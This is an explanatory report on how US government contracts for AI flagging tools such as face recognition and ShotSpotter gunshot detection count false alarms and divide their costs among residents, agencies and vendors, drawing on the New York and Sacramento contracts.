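# Who pays for false positives in government AI contracts

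## False alarms in government AI and the basic terms of a contract

Government agencies in the United States buy software that flags people, places and claims for review. Face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. Gunshot detection systems use microphones to locate possible shots, license plate readers check passing cars against lists of wanted plates, and fraud-scoring programs flag applications for public benefits. Agencies often cannot build such tools themselves. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with staff in seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI in-house.

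A wrong flag usually causes losses, which fall on some mix of the person flagged, the agency that uses the system, the taxpayers who fund the agency, and the vendor that sells or runs the system. Contract terms, purchasing rules, city ordinances and court cases divide these losses among them. The total depends on how often the flags are wrong, and a vendor's headline error rate can be a poor guide to that.

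### Errors, precision and recall

A false positive, or false alarm, is a case the system flags even though its target is absent, such as a face recognition alert on a passer-by whom the police are not looking for. A false negative, or miss, is a case the system fails to flag even though the target is present.

Some alerts fit neither label because nobody finds evidence either way, and an agency has to choose how to count these unconfirmed alerts. London's Metropolitan Police publishes a log of its street face recognition cameras, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), with separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. On January 8, 2026, the cameras produced eight alerts in Hammersmith. Officers confirmed seven as correct. The log lists the eighth as true but unconfirmed, and gives a false alert rate of 0% for the day.

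Precision is the share of alerts that are right. Recall is the share of real targets that the system catches. The false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to find that the system flags anyway. Precision shows how far to trust an alert, but sales material and news reports often quote the false positive rate for that purpose.

Suppose a city scans 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. The system has 90% recall, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,990 people. Officers receive roughly 109 alerts, of which 9 are right, so precision is about 8%.

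The cause is the rarity of the target. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out the general rule, which in words runs as follows:

odds that an alert is right = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (number of targets ÷ number of non-targets)

In the example, the first bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, and the second is 10 ÷ 99,990, or about one in 10,000. Their product is 0.09, or nine right alerts for every hundred wrong ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same software would produce 900 right alerts and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. DNA matching avoids the problem because its first bracket is around a trillion, so right matches would far outnumber wrong ones even at odds of one in a million. Few surveillance tools have a first bracket close to that size.

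Most police alerts can still be correct when targets are rare, if the false positive rate is low enough. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. At the 0.1% rate in the invented example, the three million or so faces that the cameras scanned would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, and fewer than half of all alerts would have been correct. The force also chooses where to use the cameras. The log labels the January deployments "Crime Hotspot", and the watchlist held more than 16,000 people.

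Another British force had a very different result with nearly the same error rate. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the technology, describes a British Transport Police trial that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was again about 0.0003%, but precision was zero. A single alert is too small a sample to judge the software. The trial does show that precision depends on who walks past the camera as well as on the product, which matters when an agency tries to write an accuracy promise into a contract.

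### Moving the threshold

Most flagging systems produce a score, and someone picks the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with a phone lock. If the threshold is too low, a stranger can unlock the phone, and if it is too high, the owner is locked out.

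The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed matches for the face search software in Britain's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph among about 180,000 reference images and 3,914 for people who did not.

| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for somebody in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for somebody not in it |
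|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Whether lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 is worthwhile depends on how many searches concern somebody in the database. If only 100 of every 1,000 do, the change adds about 7 correct matches and about 24 wrong ones. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, which crime-scene images often are not.

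At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches with photographs of Black women returned a false match, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. People already in the database bear the risk, because a false match makes one of them a possible suspect in someone else's case.

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that the right match threshold depends heavily on the relative harms of false matches and missed matches. The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the vendor's recommendation, but one kind of error may affect the owner much more than the other. For *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey obtained documents about British police chiefs' decision to raise the threshold on the national database. The change sharply reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced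 a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Missed leads harm the police, but much of the harm from a false match falls on the person wrongly listed.

US criminal investigators commonly run face recognition searches without a threshold. The software then always returns the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human reviewer picks one or none, according to the National Academies review. The false positive that matters is then the reviewer's choice. After a wrongful arrest, the vendor can argue that its product worked as designed, and the agency can reply that the product put an innocent person's face on the list.

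### What a false positive costs, and who bears it first

Some false positives take up only a few minutes of a person's time. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts in a year. Officers never stopped four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten were from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

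In the most serious cases, a false alarm can lead to months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US wrongful arrests tied to face recognition as of March 2026, including those of a man who spent 17 months in jail and a Tennessee grandmother who lost her home. A later paper, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), cites a count of more than a dozen.

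Without a rule or a contract that moves it, a loss stays where it lands:

| Cost | Who bears it first | What can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Time in jail | The person wrongly flagged | Nothing gives the time back; a court award or settlement may add money later |
| Lost wages, job or home | The person wrongly flagged | The same |
| Legal fees | The person wrongly flagged | A public defender, or a fee award after a successful suit |
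| A dangerous police stop | The people stopped, and to a lesser degree the officers | Police procedure, such as checking an alert before acting on it |
| Officer and staff hours spent on wrong alerts | The agency, and so the taxpayer | Fee reductions, if the contract provides for them |
| Settlements and court awards | The agency or its insurer, and so the taxpayer | A vendor's promise to reimburse the agency |
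| Lost public trust | The agency, and residents who stop calling it | Very little |

The vendor is not in the middle column. It collects its fee whether the alerts are right or wrong, and unless a court holds it liable, it pays for a false positive only if it has agreed to. It may lose business if its errors become known, but that penalty is weak and slow.

Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, put the class-action settlement over Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system at $20 million. They also report a "93% false-positive rate" for the system, meaning that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. In this report's terms, that is a precision of about 7%.

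### The terms that move the cost

The vocabulary is easier to follow with an invented contract. A city pays a vendor $10,000 a month for an alert system.

A **warranty** is a promise about how the product will perform. If the product falls short, the city can demand any remedy the contract or the law allows, such as a repair, a refund or damages. A **disclaimer** states that the vendor makes no such promise, often with the phrase "as is". One contract can include both, such as a narrow warranty that the software will match its manual and a broad disclaimer of any promise that its alerts will be correct.

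A **service level agreement** (SLA) is the part of the contract that sets measurable targets, such as the percentage of time the system must be running. A **service credit** is the reduction in fees that the vendor owes for missing a target. If the credit is 5% of a $10,000 monthly fee, the city pays $500 less for a month in which the vendor misses a target, but a person whom police wrongly stopped that month receives none of that money.

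An **indemnity** is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. A city vendor manager quoted in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* asked, "Will the vendor cover [the city] if we get sued for bias?" The city can also indemnify the vendor. A **liability cap** is the most one party can have to pay the other under the contract, often a sum tied to recent fees. **Comparative fault** reduces what one party owes in proportion to the other's share of the blame.

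The indemnity, the liability cap and any exemption from the cap together determine how much the vendor pays. Suppose a city settles a wrongful-arrest suit for $1 million, and the vendor has agreed to indemnify the city for the vendor's share of the fault. An arbitrator puts that share at 30% because officers skipped a required check, so the vendor owes $300,000. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees of $120,000, and the cap covers the indemnity, the vendor pays $120,000 and the city pays $880,000. If the contract exempts the indemnity from the cap, the vendor pays the full $300,000.

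**Termination** is the right to end the contract, either because the other side broke it or, where the contract allows, for any reason after notice. It stops future payments and errors but does not by itself remedy past ones. City employees also described struggling to leave vendors whose products other systems had come to depend on.

A contract binds the parties who sign it, here the city and the vendor. The person wrongly flagged is usually not a party, so they cannot collect a service credit, ordinarily cannot enforce a warranty, and have to find a claim in some other body of law. The city and the vendor could write rights for outsiders into their contract. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson 2023), a study of state AI contracts for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, recommends something close to this for people who receive government support.

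### How agencies buy

How an agency buys an AI system affects whether anyone negotiates these terms. Under competitive bidding, the agency publishes a request for proposals, scores the bids and negotiates the final contract with the winner. In one city, a panel of ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then invited the top three to give demonstrations. Reviews designed for ordinary software typically don't check whether the product works as claimed, because buyers assume that programmers built it correctly.

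Exemptions let an agency skip competitive bidding, either through a sole-source purchase from one chosen vendor or through an emergency exemption. Fergusson found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the consulting firm Deloitte contracted with at least eight states for its unemployment claims system and made over $410 million without a competitive bid.

In cooperative purchasing, one government negotiates a contract that many others can then use. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's collection came through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative program run by the national association of state purchasing officials. Fergusson treats this route as a way around competitive bidding, whereas Kim and Kesari stress that a lead state does hold competitive bidding. Both can be right, since the states that join later hold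 none of their own. A liability cap or disclaimer that the lead state accepted can thus pass to dozens of governments, and city staff said that buyers who adopt another government's contract often do not renegotiate it.

Small purchases get the least scrutiny. Below a dollar limit that varies by city, an employee may be able to buy a tool with a government purchasing card and accept the vendor's terms of use unchanged. Some tools are free. The data company Palantir, for example, donated a predictive policing system to New Orleans. If the terms of a free tool capped liability at the fees paid, the cap would be zero.

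Even cities that bargain hard negotiate before they know much about the errors. The cities in the interviews had to sign before they could use a product behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. By then, the agency can usually change the contract only through an amendment the vendor agrees to.

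## How contracts measure a system's errors

A contract can penalize only the errors that its performance formula counts. Gunshot detection is a useful example because some cities' formulas are public. SoundThinking, which was called ShotSpotter until April 2023, sells the best-known system, still named ShotSpotter. Sensors on buildings pick up loud bangs, and software locates each one and discards those that do not resemble gunfire. A company employee then reviews the rest and decides, usually in under a minute, whether to alert the police.

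Cities are still signing these contracts. Buchanan (2026) reported in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that Phoenix renewed its $6 million gunshot detection contract in December 2026, and that there is limited data to show the technology is effective.

### New York's formula

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) paid about $45 million for ShotSpotter between 2014 and mid-2023. For most of that time, the contract had no accuracy target. A renewal in 2021 added one, in force from March 2022, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024 by the city's chief financial officer, sets out how it works. Each borough gets its own score:

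performance = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

The formula's target is 90%. Published alerts are those the company sends to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the sensors did not detect. "False negatives" would usually include these, but here the term covers only shootings that the system picked up and the software or the reviewer dismissed as some other noise. The formula has no separate term for false alarms. It includes them in published alerts, which count as successes.

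In January 2022, two months before the target took effect, the system sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2 others, for a score of 84% (102 ÷ 122). The company could have reached 90% by catching 8 of those 20 shootings (110 ÷ 122), or by missing the same 20 and sending 78 more alerts for fireworks and backfiring cars (180 ÷ 200). Under this formula, a vendor meets the target if it sends at least nine alerts for each known miss, whether or not the alerts are for gunfire.

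The actual monthly figures show how much the score depends on the number of alerts. Manhattan had 21 misses in April 2022, one more than in January, but its score rose to 88% because the system sent 149 alerts instead of 102. The higher score was fair if April simply had more gunfire, but it would have been the same if firecrackers had set off all 47 extra alerts.

Nothing in the audit suggests that the company sent alerts it believed to be false, and it could lose the contract if it sent too many. The incentive affects doubtful cases, where a reviewer has seconds to judge an ambiguous bang. The formula lowers the score for a wrongly dismissed shot and raises it for a wrong alert.

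The formula also requires less proof for successes than for errors. An alert counts in the company's favor without evidence that anyone fired a gun. A miss counts against it only if the police learn of the shooting through another source, such as a 911 call, and report it to the company. This matters because the company's main selling point is that most gunfire is never reported to 911. In a letter replying to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) put the unreported share in New York at 75 to 80%, citing a police commissioner's report. If the same share of the shootings that the system misses went unreported, the 20 known misses in January would imply 80 to 100 actual misses, and Manhattan's score would be between 50% and 56%. This estimate is rough, since patrols also come across shootings that nobody has called in, but the 84% leaves out an unknown number of misses.

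New York's contract is stricter than most in that it scores each borough separately. SoundThinking notes that its other customers usually score their whole coverage area at once. Manhattan accounted for about 7 of New York's 90 covered square miles, so a citywide average could easily have hidden its poor results. Manhattan missed the 90% target in 8 of the 12 months of 2022. According to the audit, every other borough met the target that year, but the company's own monthly table shows Staten Island below 90% in April and June, and the company gave a service credit for that quarter.

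### Sacramento's 2025 contract

The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), a five-year contract worth up to $2.65 million, promises that ShotSpotter will detect 90% of outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 meters. The score is the share of accurately located incidents in the total of three counts:

| Count | What the contract includes in it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately located | Gunfire incidents placed within 25 meters of the confirmed shooter's location | Raises it |
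| Mislocated | Verified incidents placed farther away than that | Lowers it |
| Not detected | Verified incidents that the system did not report | Lowers it |
| False alarms | No such count | None |

An incident is verified if the police have "physical or other credible evidence" of gunfire. The contract applies "verified" to the two kinds of error but not to successes, much like the uneven standard of proof in New York. But an accurate location has to be close to the *confirmed* shooter's location, which could mean that successes need evidence too, so the contract supports either reading.

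Whether every alert counts as gunfire, or only alerts backed by evidence, could decide whether the guarantee ever applies. It takes effect only once the measurements are "Statistically Significant", which here means that the parties have measured across an entire coverage area, for at least 30 days of seasonally normal weather, and counted a minimum number of incidents. The minimum is 30 for a system of up to three square miles and ten per square mile for larger ones, so Sacramento's 7.84 square miles, taken together, would need 79. The city had 4,136 alerts from 2020 to 2024, or about 207 a quarter, which is more than enough if every alert counts. If only alerts backed by evidence count, and Sacramento's police confirmed 13% of them, as New York's did in June 2023, there would be about 27 a quarter, fewer than even a single small area needs.

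Other definitions also limit the guarantee to unsuppressed shots of more than .25 caliber fired fully outdoors, which excludes shots from doorways, windows and vehicles. The guarantee does not apply on Independence Day, on New Year's Eve or within 48 hours of either, when the company filters out sounds it takes to be fireworks. The city receives no service credit if the company misses only the detection target. When a reviewer cannot tell whether a sound was gunfire, the contract requires the company to send an alert anyway, labeled as probable gunfire. That may be sensible when someone could be wounded, but the police have agreed to receive doubtful alerts under a formula that does not count the wrong ones.

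SoundThinking describes its contracts differently in its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal of a police-reform group. The company says it is "absolutely false" that it is not contractually liable for false alerts, and describes a 90% guarantee in which the error rate is false positives plus false negatives, divided by total alerts plus false negatives. This formula would be much better for the police. Applied to Manhattan in January 2022, it gives the same 84%, but 78 additional false alarms would lower the score to 51% if the police reported them. New York's formula and Sacramento's definitions leave out false positives, though contracts with other cities may include them. In a separate public letter, SoundThinking describes the 90% as a rate for "detecting, classifying, and publishing outdoor gunfire incidents", which is close to what the Sacramento contract promises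 and does not cover false alarms.

The target can also be negotiated. In an older contract, the City of South Bend's *ShotSpotter Services Agreement*, the company agreed to design the system to detect at least 80% of outdoor gunfire.

### What the New York auditors counted

Because the contract score does not count false alarms, the New York City Comptroller's auditors used a spreadsheet in which the NYPD records what officers found after each alert. The department treats an alert as a confirmed shooting if there is supporting evidence, such as shell casings, a gun, a victim, video, an eyewitness or a 911 call reporting gunfire.

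The auditors started with July 2022, the month with the lowest contract score, and September 2022, the most recent month then available. Police had confirmed 20% of the alerts in July and 17% in September. Because those shares were low, the auditors added the first six months of 2023, when the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 13%. They chose the months by judgment, not at random, and warn that the results cannot be projected to other periods.

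In those six months of 2023, the contract score was above 90% in all five boroughs. July 2022, chosen because it had the worst contract score, had the highest confirmed share of the eight months. Eight months are too few to prove that the two measures move in opposite directions, but a department watching only the contract score would not have known the confirmed share.

For June 2023 the auditors also estimated how long officers spent on alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting:

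| Outcome | Alerts | Share | Average time per alert | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not included | not included |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| All alerts | 940 | 100% | | 426.9 hours |

The total equals about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert, and twice that if two did. This is an estimate because the police log records when officers reported an outcome, which may not be when they left the scene. The NYPD pointed out that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, so nobody is called in on overtime. The police and the public instead lose the other work those officers would have done. The hours spent on alerts do not affect the vendor's score.

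The confirmation rate was also low over a longer period. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization that opposes the technology, filed a records request and obtained the same NYPD spreadsheet, which covers 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Police confirmed 16.57% of them.

### Does unconfirmed mean false?

The NYPD and the vendor, SoundThinking, both reject the confirmed share as a measure of accuracy, and they are right that an officer who finds nothing has not shown that nobody fired a gun. SoundThinking says that revolvers do not eject shell casings, people who fire from cars take the casings with them, and witnesses and even victims often refuse to talk. The company also provided five recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it says anyone would recognize as gunfire. The NYPD adds that the spreadsheet records only the first visit to the scene and that detectives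 may confirm some shootings later, but the department does not track how many, so nobody can test the claim.

Some critics blur the distinction between false and unconfirmed alerts. When the audit came out, Comptroller Brad Lander complained of police "chasing down car backfires and construction noise", according to Security Management's *NYPD Officers Spent Thousands of Hours Responding to Unconfirmed Gunshot Detect Alerts*, but the audit had not established what the unconfirmed sounds were. Brooklyn Defender Services also sometimes calls alerts false when its data show they were unconfirmed, perhaps because the NYPD's spreadsheet labels both kinds "FALSE".

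The June 2023 figures put precision between 13%, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. The vendor's argument is a reason not to assume that precision was as low as 13%, but it isn't evidence that it was close to 95%.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that many unconfirmed alerts are false. In the Brooklyn Defender Services data, alerts rise by 200 to 250% around July 4 and by 175 to 375% around New Year's Eve, and the confirmed share drops. Fireworks probably explain most of the increase, although some people do fire guns to celebrate. The organization also cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts in which 16% of Boston's alerts matched ordinary city noises such as fireworks, backfiring vehicles and construction.

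The 911 records allow another rough estimate of precision. In June 2023, 89 of New York's 122 confirmed alerts had a matching 911 call. The 818 unconfirmed alerts presumably had none, because a call reporting gunfire is enough to confirm an alert. The company says 20 to 25% of real gunfire prompts a call. If so, roughly 360 to 450 of the 940 alerts were real shootings, a precision of 38 to 47%.

The result depends heavily on the reporting rate. The company's auditors quote a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported, which would put precision at about 79%. But that estimate used ShotSpotter data, and critics object that such figures assume every alert is a gunshot and so count each false alarm as an unreported shooting. SoundThinking rejects the objection. Sacramento's staff report similarly lists 3,529 alerts without a call from the public among the system's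 achievements, although these could equally be false alarms.

However many errors there are, they are not spread evenly. Brooklyn Defender Services calculated that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the citywide average. The sensors are mostly in areas with many shootings, so this doesn't necessarily mean the software works worse there, but residents still get more visits from officers who expect to meet someone with a gun.

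The auditors recommended a better performance standard. The NYPD replied that it was open to one but that nobody had proposed a specific formula. It instead renewed the contract for three years and about $21.8 million, as SoundThinking (2025) announced. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller objected to an optional fourth year that the city's procurement rules did not allow, and again raised the issue of the incentive the contract gives the vendor. SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year.

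### Where the 97% figure comes from

The company advertises much better numbers than any in the New York spreadsheet. ShotSpotter (2021) claimed 97% accuracy and a false positive rate under 0.5% "of all reported gunfire incidents". The second figure is a share of alerts, not of harmless noises, so it amounts to a claim that precision is above 99.5%.

Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) supports both figures. SoundThinking commissioned the audit from Edgeworth, a consulting firm, which used the company's own count of alerts and list of errors. An error is listed only if a police department reports it and SoundThinking, after reviewing the report, agrees that it occurred. Any alert that nobody reports counts as correct. On that basis, the system was 97.63% accurate in 2022, and 0.36% of its 270,367 alerts, or about 970, were false positives.

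New York's police labeled 47 alerts unfounded in June 2023. That was 5% of the month's alerts, about fourteen times the national rate that Edgeworth found, even without counting unconfirmed alerts as errors. Firecrackers before Independence Day may have made June unusually bad, but a more likely reason for most of the gap is that police departments do not report every false alarm. SoundThinking says agencies' standard practice is to report errors rather than confirm alerts. Under its convention, a city that reports no errors has a false positive rate of zero. Campaign Zero complained that Chicago had reported no false positives for six months of 2021.

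Edgeworth tested whether lax reporting inflated the result. It first dropped the customers that reported the fewest potential errors. It then assumed instead that those customers had reported as often as the one at the 10th percentile, and that every additional report identified a false alarm. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in each test. This shows that a few negligent customers are not inflating the average, but not how accurate the system would be if all customers investigated their alerts closely, because the customer at the 10th percentile itself reports less often than about 90% of the others.

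Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) concluded that the methods behind the 97% accuracy figure and a 0.41% false positive rate lack a reasonable level of scientific rigor. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company has largely skipped the validation testing and error-rate analysis expected of a forensic method. On its web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, SoundThinking cites the Edgeworth figure in response to a question about testing for false alerts. A real test would involve setting off guns and firecrackers at known times and places, without telling the reviewers, and counting the alerts for each.

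### Face recognition: test scores and police photographs

Face recognition vendors often quote buyers accuracy figures from laboratory tests. In the best-known tests, developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on its own collections of photographs. Most of the people in these photographs were facing the camera for a mugshot, a visa or a border check.

Like the British laboratory, NIST measures both how often a search misses somebody who is in the database and how often it returns a wrong face for somebody who is not. It can also score an algorithm without a threshold, which is how many detectives use one, by checking only whether the right person appears at the top of the list of candidates. The count of wrong faces is then useless, because every search returns somebody. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy on this basis is reporting only recall, the share of searches that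 find a person who is in the database. A contract that adopts the figure leaves out false positives, as New York's gunshot formula does.

Requiring a higher hit rate can increase false positives. Suppose a contract for the software the National Physical Laboratory tested had required a 99% hit rate. The software would have fallen short at a threshold of 0.85, and the vendor could have complied by lowering the threshold to 0.80, where false positives were more than ten times as common.

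A test that reports both false positives and false negatives still does not give the error rate in police work, partly because the photographs are different. Detectives often search with a security camera still taken from above, in poor light, with part of the face hidden. Such an image contains less identifying information, so the right face tends to score lower. If a detective lowers the threshold to compensate, the search returns more wrong faces. NIST has tested some poorer images, including webcam pictures and side views, but the results for good mugshots look best in a bid.

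The size of the database also affects the error rate. Suppose a police force runs the same software at the 0.80 threshold on a database ten times as large as in the British test, and each additional face is as likely as the others to produce a false match. The chance that a search for someone not in the database returns at least one false match rises from 2.7% to about 24%. If 100 of every 1,000 searches are for someone in the database, the share of returned matches that are correct falls from about 80% to about 31%. Some algorithms adjust their scores to offset the size of the database, so a buyer would have to ask whether the product does this.

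NIST's algorithm tests end when the software returns its list of candidates, but an arrest also depends on whom the reviewer picks from the list and how officers check that choice. With live street cameras, police can often check an alert on the spot by asking the person for identification, so London's Metropolitan Police can publish a count of false alerts. After a search with a crime-scene photograph, police may learn of a mistake only if the suspect proves it. The number of known wrongful arrests is therefore a minimum, and dividing it by the number of searches would not give an error rate.

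An agency could get closer to one by testing the product on its own closed cases before signing. It would need old crime-scene images of people it has since identified, some in the database and some not, and would run them at the threshold it plans to use. If it also gave its reviewers the results without the answers, it could measure how many mistakes they add and how many they catch.

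## What vendors promise, disclaim and refund

An agency can claim money for wrong alerts only if the vendor made a promise about them. The City of Sacramento's gunshot detection contract contains several promises, but none about false alarms. The text that staff sent to the city council in September 2025 is SoundThinking's own master agreement, with an addendum for ShotSpotter.

### The warranty and its limits

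SoundThinking warrants that its software will work in "substantial conformity" with the company's standard user guides, training material and product specifications, and that the software is free of viruses.

The vendor writes the standard by which the city must judge the product. The contract classes the documentation as SoundThinking's confidential trade secret and does not attach it, so a resident reading the contract cannot tell what the software should do. The city could use this warranty if the alert app stopped showing locations as the manual describes, but the warranty would be much harder to use against a false alarm. If the manual describes an alert as a sound that a trained reviewer judged to be gunfire, an alert for a backfiring car fits that description whenever a reviewer mistook it for gunfire.

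SoundThinking does not promise that the service will be "error free". It rejects any warranty of fitness for "high-risk purposes requiring fail-safe performance", which arguably include sending armed officers to a suspected shooting. It also disclaims the warranties of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose, which US sales law adds to a sale of goods unless the seller excludes them. Merchantability means that goods suit their ordinary use. Fitness for a particular purpose means that they suit the buyer's special use, if the seller knew of it and the buyer relied on the seller's judgment. Lawyers can dispute whether either warranty would otherwise apply to a software subscription, but the disclaimer excludes both here.

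Sacramento's staff considered false alarms when they chose the product. They told the council that a SoundThinking employee reviews every possible shot, which makes false alerts less likely, while the one comparable competitor relied on AI alone. The only measurable promise about those reviewers is that they will handle 90% of incidents within 60 seconds. The contract also has an "entire agreement" clause, which replaces both sides' earlier statements. If a salesperson had quoted staff a false alarm rate, the city could not enforce it as a term of the contract. A fraud claim might survive the clause, but the city would have to prove much more than that the rate was wrong.

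SoundThinking sells a license plate reader called PlateRanger in partnership with Rekor, and the same master agreement leaves both its license terms and its warranties to Rekor's own license. Sacramento's order covers only gunshot detection. A city that added PlateRanger would have to look to Rekor's license for any promise about misread plates.

### Who takes the risk of acting on an alert

The ShotSpotter addendum contains the clause that matters most for false alarms. SoundThinking disclaims responsibility for anything the city does, or fails to do, in reliance on an alert. The city "expressly assumes all risks and liability" for its dispatch decisions and their consequences, including death, injury and property damage.

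Suppose a reviewer mistakes firecrackers for gunfire, and officers who arrive expecting a gunman injure a bystander. The clause puts the loss on the city rather than the company, because the city decided to send the officers. It does not bind the bystander, who never signed the contract.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. The company detects a sound, but the police decide how many officers to send, how to approach and whether to stop anyone. A vendor that had to pay for every bad police response would be insuring conduct it cannot control, and would charge for doing so.

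But the police buy the alerts to act on them quickly. The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that in June 2023 officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds after an alert, which leaves little time to check whether the sound was gunfire. The assumption-of-risk clause makes no exception for an alert that a reviewer sent carelessly. SoundThinking separately agrees to indemnify the city for some of the company's own wrongdoing, but the addendum prevails wherever it conflicts with the main agreement. The company could therefore argue that the assumption of risk narrows the indemnity. The city could answer that it accepted the risk of its own decisions, not the reviewer's.

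The addendum also makes the city solely responsible for using the system lawfully. If an alert becomes an issue in court, SoundThinking charges the city separately for an expert witness, at $350 an hour plus travel, whatever the outcome. It does not promise that the court will accept the witness's opinion.

Vendors can also limit their exposure by describing their output as a lead for investigators rather than as evidence. ShotSpotter's *Respond Services Agreement* (2022), drafted for the city of DeSoto, Texas, describes SoundThinking's automatic report on the timing and location of each shot as "not a court-admissible document". The wording for Sacramento is softer, describing the report as primarily an investigative aid, though the company offers certified copies that may be useful in court for limited purposes. Under either wording, the police have to confirm what the report indicates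 before they rely on it, and if they don't, the vendor can point to how it described the report.

### What a service credit is worth

The service level agreement sets three standards: the 90% target for detecting and locating gunfire, the 60-second review, and 99.9% system availability. Sacramento gets one free week of service for each quarter in which SoundThinking misses at least two of them.

Sacramento pays $530,889 a year, or about $10,200 a week. If the company missed two standards in every quarter of a year, the credit would total about $40,800, or 7.7% of the annual fee. The credit could be smaller, because it covers only the "affected Coverage Area" and Sacramento has three. A week in the smallest, in the east of the city, costs about $2,400.

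The city would also wait a long time for the money, because SoundThinking applies the credit at a future renewal and the current term runs until June 2030. A credit from the first months of the contract would arrive almost five years later. If Sacramento did not renew, it would have no other way under the contract to collect the credit. Renewal may also raise the price by 5% for customers who pay less than the list price. For Sacramento that would be about $26,500 a year, more than the credits from two failed quarters.

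New York's figures offer a way to estimate what unproductive alerts cost Sacramento. In June 2023, 87% of New York's alerts did not lead to a confirmed shooting, and officers spent an average of 31 minutes on each of those. Sacramento averaged about 827 alerts a year from 2020 to 2024. At the same rates, its unproductive alerts would take about 375 hours a year if one officer answered each alert, and 750 if two did. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost the city between $37,500 and $75,000 a year. The largest possible credit is of similar size, but it does not depend on those hours, so Sacramento could have hundreds of false alarms in a year and receive nothing.

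New York negotiated better terms:

| | Sacramento, 2025 | New York, from March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a credit | Missing at least two of three standards in a quarter | Missing the 90% target in at least two months of a quarter, in any borough |
| Size of the credit | One week's fee for the affected area | Two weeks' fees for the affected borough |
| Most the city can earn in a year | 7.7% of the annual fee | 15.4% of the annual fee |
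| How the city receives it | Lower fee at a future renewal | Lower invoice for the next year, credit toward an expansion, or a refund if the city does not renew |
| Effect of false alarms | None | None |

The most useful difference for New York is that missing the detection target is enough by itself, which it is not in Sacramento.

Even so, the credits are small compared with the contract. Manhattan fell below 90% in April, June, July and September 2022, which should have earned credits for two quarters. New York's renewal cost about $22 million for three years of service across some 90 square miles, or roughly $81,000 per square mile a year. At that rate, two weeks of service for Manhattan's seven square miles cost about $22,000, so the two credits together would be worth about $44,000, compared with a total bill of over $7 million a year.

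Manhattan's score was below 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, but above 90% in every month of the first half of 2023. The company told the auditors that it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem. The credit may have encouraged this work, but the risk of losing a $22 million customer is a stronger incentive than a penalty of $22,000 a quarter.

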